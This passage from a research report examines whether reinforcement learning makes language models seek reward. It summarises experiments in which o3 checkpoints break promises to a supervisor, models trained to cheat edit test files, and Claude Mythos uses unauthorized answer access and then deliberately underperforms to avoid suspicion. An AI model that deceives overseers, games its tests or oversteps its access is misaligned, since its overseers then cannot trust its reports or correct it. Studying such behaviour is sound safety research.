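They then tested four checkpoints, versions saved at different stages, from a reinforcement learning run aimed at o3's capabilities. None of the checkpoints had received safety training, so we can't infer from the results how the released o3 would have behaved. The researchers made 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three coding styles, both directions, and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. They included EU law as an authority that a model would have little reason to care about when writing code.

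On average over 14 sets of tasks, the gap between the grader and each other authority grew during training, while the gaps among the other three changed little. This pattern alone doesn't prove that the grader gained influence, because users, leadership and EU law might all have lost the same amount instead, although EU law presumably had little to lose. Later checkpoints might also have absorbed the documents better, which would enlarge any existing preference and leave gaps near zero unchanged. Højmark and colleagues examined this possibility and several others, and found that none adequately explained the rise.

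The increase was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on longer programming exercises that the models worked through step by step. The researchers don't know why. The models may have been less inclined to seek reward on the longer exercises, or may have recalled the documents less often.

Coding style is a harmless thing to disagree about, so the researchers repeated the test with honesty. In one task, a model needs a file-editing tool to finish its work. To get the necessary permissions, it has to promise a supervisor that it will never use the tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. These are the rates at which they broke the promise, with the log-odds gaps worked out from the formula without smoothing:

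| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Switching the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. A second task, which put the model under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

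The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so teaching the model that dishonesty is rewarded does not explain the 87 percent. Its behaviour changed only when it learned that the grader rewards honesty, which suggests that it had been assuming all along that the grader rewarded finishing the task. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the model recalled that leadership treats broken promises as failures. It then considered whether the grader would pass an honest answer, decided that the tests would fail, and broke its promise.

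The 9 percent figure is also more informative about motives. A model that only wanted the tests to pass, or that had a fixed habit of cheating, would have broken its promise under either belief. The late checkpoint can't have been honest to please leadership, because the documents in that case said leadership wanted the task finished. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more salient in general, but this doesn't explain the difference between the two copies, since both read about honesty.

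### Models trained to cheat

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, supplied two models that had learned to edit the test files when it trained them on coding tasks. On short Python tasks, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b followed the grader's preference about comprehensions by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the figure rose from 2 to 15. Redwood had already judged that gpt-oss-120b had learned to cheat more strongly than Kimi K2.5.

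This result bears on whether such training teaches only particular tricks, as Yudelson and Ivanov concluded about the models they trained. A model that had only learned to edit test files would have no reason to write comprehensions to suit the grader, and the invented documents never mentioned test files. At least in gpt-oss-120b, learning to cheat seems to have been accompanied by a broader responsiveness to the grader. Other models that game their tests may not become more responsive, and Kimi's smaller change suggests that the effect can be weak.

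### How far the result extends

The evidence about o3 comes from one training run, and most of the tasks were short. The experiment also compares the grader with only three other authorities, and something it left out, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence the models more than the grader does. Each reported rate comes from one fine-tuned copy. When the researchers repeated an earlier version of one test five times on a smaller model, the final rates were all between 82 and 86 percent, but the five copies were fine-tuned on mostly the same documents.

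Fine-tuning might also change a model in unintended ways, and more capable models might notice that someone had implanted a belief. The researchers needed many attempts to get reliable results. They warn that if the method found no effect in a new model, the model might not be seeking reward, or the method might have failed.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had released versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The effect did not appear, which is a reason not to assume that all such training produces reward-seeking. This doesn't undermine the o3 result, because the two models were trained differently and a weaker belief change in Olmo 3 could also have hidden an effect.

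### What counts as seeking reward

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Turner's "reward optimizer", which reliably chooses reward over its task, needn't represent anything. Neither definition includes the other:

| System | Reward-seeking? | Reward optimizer? |
|---|---|---|
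| A simple network that has picked up a habit of pressing its own reward button | No, it represents no grader | Yes, if it reliably does this instead of its task |
| A model that solves the user's problem in the style it thinks the grader likes | Yes | Unknown, because it never has to give up the task |
| A model that pleases graders only to avoid modification | Yes, while graders can affect it | Only if it would sacrifice the task for reward |
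| A boat in a racing game that circles for points and never finishes | No | Arguably, within that game |

OpenAI described the boat experiment in 2016. Højmark and colleagues exclude the boat because it wasn't aware of its situation. Turner would presumably call its behavior specification gaming, but his definition alone doesn't clearly exclude it if the task is to finish the race.

Their definition requires a representation, but the experiment measures only behaviour. Inferring one from the other is fairly safe here, because the information about the grader was in the training documents and not in the prompt, so a copy that acts on it must have stored it in some form. The experiment also goes further than finding the cheese channels in the maze network, which might have worked like a thermostat's temperature reading. Both copies stored beliefs about the grader and about leadership, and the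 experiment tested which of those beliefs controlled their behaviour. The result is evidence about the target, although it doesn't locate the target inside the network.

Anthropic has looked for something similar inside its own models. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic reported that steering Claude Fable 5's internal activity against its representation of graders changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The representation therefore affected what the model did, but a model could also use it just to work out what a task requires.

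The definition deliberately covers both a model that wants approval for itself and a model that wants it as a means to something else, since the two behave alike as long as a grader can still affect them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the late checkpoint valued approval in itself. Anyone who cites it as proof that o3 "wants reward" for its own sake is making a claim that the researchers left open.

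### Turner's forecasts

Turner has made two forecasts that someone could check against these results. The first is the prediction described earlier, which a credible published result would refute by showing a system that meets all of these conditions:

- It chooses a higher reward signal over completing its task more than 70 percent of the time, across diverse tasks.
- It came to do this through standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or training on demonstrations of doing so.
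- It tries to influence the signal itself, for instance by changing stored values or deceiving the process that assigns reward.

One half of the honesty test comes close to meeting the first condition. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91 percent of the time, even though this usually meant leaving the task unfinished. But the early checkpoint, which was much less responsive to the grader, kept its promise 76 percent of the time under the same belief. A model can therefore pass the 70 percent mark just by being honest. The condition would be a better test if it required the model to change its choice when the reward moved to the other option. Two tasks about honesty also fall far short of the diverse set Turner asked for.

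The o3 checkpoints meet the second condition reasonably well, because they had been through a real training run and the invented documents contained no demonstrations of reward-seeking. The version of gpt-oss-120b that the researchers trained directly to satisfy its grader does not meet it.

The third condition clearly isn't met. Writing comprehensions to suit a grader doesn't interfere with the grading process, and a model that breaks its promise deceives a supervisor who doesn't assign the reward. Højmark and colleagues describe an incident with Anthropic's Claude Mythos that comes closer. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". That was an attempt to mislead whoever checked the score, but a single incident doesn't show what the model reliably prefers.

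So Turner's first forecast still stands. His second is that no such result will be shown to come from reinforcement learning itself, as opposed to stories about what AIs are like. It would fail if the first forecast failed and researchers also found the behaviour in a model never trained on text about AI, showed that it persisted after they removed the stereotype of misbehaving AIs, or credibly traced it to the dynamics of training alone. The o3 experiment provides none of this evidence. The trend during o3's training suggests that reinforcement learning contributed, but o3 had been trained on text about AI before the reinforcement learning began.

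Both forecasts survive, but this is only partly reassuring, because a model that seeks reward could mislead its developers without tampering with its reward signal. Turner had said that experiments hadn't tested for models that choose actions to get reward without tampering with it. Højmark and colleagues have now tested for something close to that and found a good deal of it in a late checkpoint.

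### Why training might spread reward-seeking

These results do not explain why reinforcement learning would make a model care more about its grader. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) ask which motivations would survive training. They start from the principle that training strengthens whatever patterns inside a model lead to rewarded behaviour, which is Turner's account of reward as something that changes a model.

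They call a pattern a motivation if it favours actions that it "believes" will bring about some result. They say explicitly that this describes the AI's behaviour, and they don't claim that any part of the AI is structured like a motivation or a belief. Motivations in this sense are what this report earlier called attributed goals.

A coding agent's reward might depend on how many tests it passes and on a score from another model. An agent that wants reward does as well as possible in this training. An agent that wants to gain power later, like Carlsmith's schemer, can do equally well, and so can one with a patchwork of narrower motivations, such as passing tests and pleasing the scoring model. An agent that wants to do what the developers intended does slightly worse if some tests are faulty, because it will write correct code and fail those tests.

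Training strengthens some motivations only while the agent has no better way to satisfy them. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the log file where its reward is recorded. If it can't edit the file, it has to pass the tests to get a high number, so training strengthens the motivation. If it learns to edit the file, but training uses a separate copy of the number, the edits don't increase the reward used in training.

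This repairs the textbook argument that Turner criticized, which took "reinforcement learning maximizes reward" to mean that the trained system wants reward. The new premise is that wanting reward is one of several motivations that produce well-rewarded behaviour. This is easier to defend but supports a weaker conclusion, because motivations that score equally well can't be told apart by their scores alone.

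Mallen and Shlegeris therefore add implicit priors, their term for anything else that makes training more likely to produce one motivation than another. They think simplicity might favour a single general motivation, while speed might favour the patchwork of narrow habits, which skip the reasoning about reward. Models also keep much of what they learned from text, and training can't reinforce cheats they never try.

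Developers also select models when they test them and decide whether to release them. In such a test, they could offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wanted reward would accept, even if it knew that developers would then try to remove that tendency. A model that wanted to keep its influence would refuse, to avoid exposure. If the model believed the offer, this test could separate two motives that the contrastive measure combines. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes the related point that reward-seeking is one of a family of equally successful motivations, with no special status among them.

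### Variety in training

The most specific reason to expect reward-seeking to beat the patchwork is one that Turner noted in 2022, that it might help with many kinds of task at once. *Physics of RL* explores this with a simplified mathematical model. In each attempt at a task, the AI either reasons about how to get reward or relies on skills specific to that task. The model resembles the replicator equation from evolutionary biology:

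$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p\,(1-p)\,(R_{\text{seek}}-R_{\text{other}})$$

Here $p$ is the share of attempts that involve reasoning about reward, and the two $R$ terms are the average rewards with and without it. If $p$ starts at 0.1 percent and attempts with such reasoning receive 0.1 more reward on average for 30 units of time, until the task-specific skills catch up, $p$ reaches only about 2 percent and stops growing. If practice on other tasks also strengthens the habit, so that the log-odds of such reasoning rise three times as fast, $p$ reaches about 89 percent over the same period.

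The post's own model is more complicated and also lets specific skills carry over between tasks. In its simulations, the rarer reasoning about reward is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it takes over. This result assumes that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as specific skills do. A commenter pointed out that generality isn't unique to reward-seeking, since arithmetic is also useful for many tasks. Varied training might equally favour ordinary abilities that transfer well.

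The discussion below the post also showed another ambiguity in "reward-seeking". The post's author distinguished taking actions that lead to high reward from thinking about the grading process and optimizing for that. Another commenter replied that this merges two questions, whether the AI plans ahead and whether it treats the grading process as something it could change. An AI might plan carefully to satisfy a grader that it takes as fixed, or develop a habit of tampering without any planning. In the o3 experiment, models tried to satisfy a grader that they treated as fixed, whereas Turner's third condition requires an attempt to change the grader.

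*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes a more general approach based on the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average level of a trait changes. Let $s_t(x,a)$ be how strongly output $a$ to input $x$ shows a trait at step $t$, and $\pi_t$ the policy. The change in the average level $T$ is then

$$T_{t+1}-T_t=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a(\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t)\,s_t\Big]+\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a\pi_{t+1}\,(s_{t+1}-s_t)\Big]$$

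The first term is selection, in which outputs with the trait become more or less common. The second is transmission, in which the same output comes to have more or less of the trait. If the trait is a visible feature of the text, such as mentioning a grader, the transmission term is zero.

Suppose 10 of 100 attempts mention a grader, and 8 of those 10 pass, compared with 45 of the other 90. Each pass earns a reward of 1 and each failure earns 0. If a training update weights each attempt in proportion to its reward, the share that mentions a grader rises from 10 percent to 8/53, or about 15 percent, even though the reward depends only on passing. Perhaps thinking about the grader helped, or perhaps the model mentions graders when it is reasoning carefully, and the careful reasoning helped. Mentions become more common in either case, so an increase during training is only weak evidence that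 mentioning the grader helps earn the reward.

Reward-seeking as Højmark and colleagues define it is harder to track, because it depends on what a model represents. The way the model represents its grader may change during training, so a measurement fitted to one checkpoint may not work on the next. *Trait Hitchhiking* warns that researchers may have to refit the measurement each time, which makes the transmission term difficult to interpret. The contrastive method doesn't require fitting a detector to the model's internal states, but researchers have to implant the beliefs again at every checkpoint.

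In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring these pressures. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a way to compare and test arguments so far made mostly in words. One is the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. The o3 results can't test that hypothesis because they track a single training run. A direct test would train copies of a model on narrower and wider ranges of tasks with equal computing power and compare how strongly each copy follows its grader.
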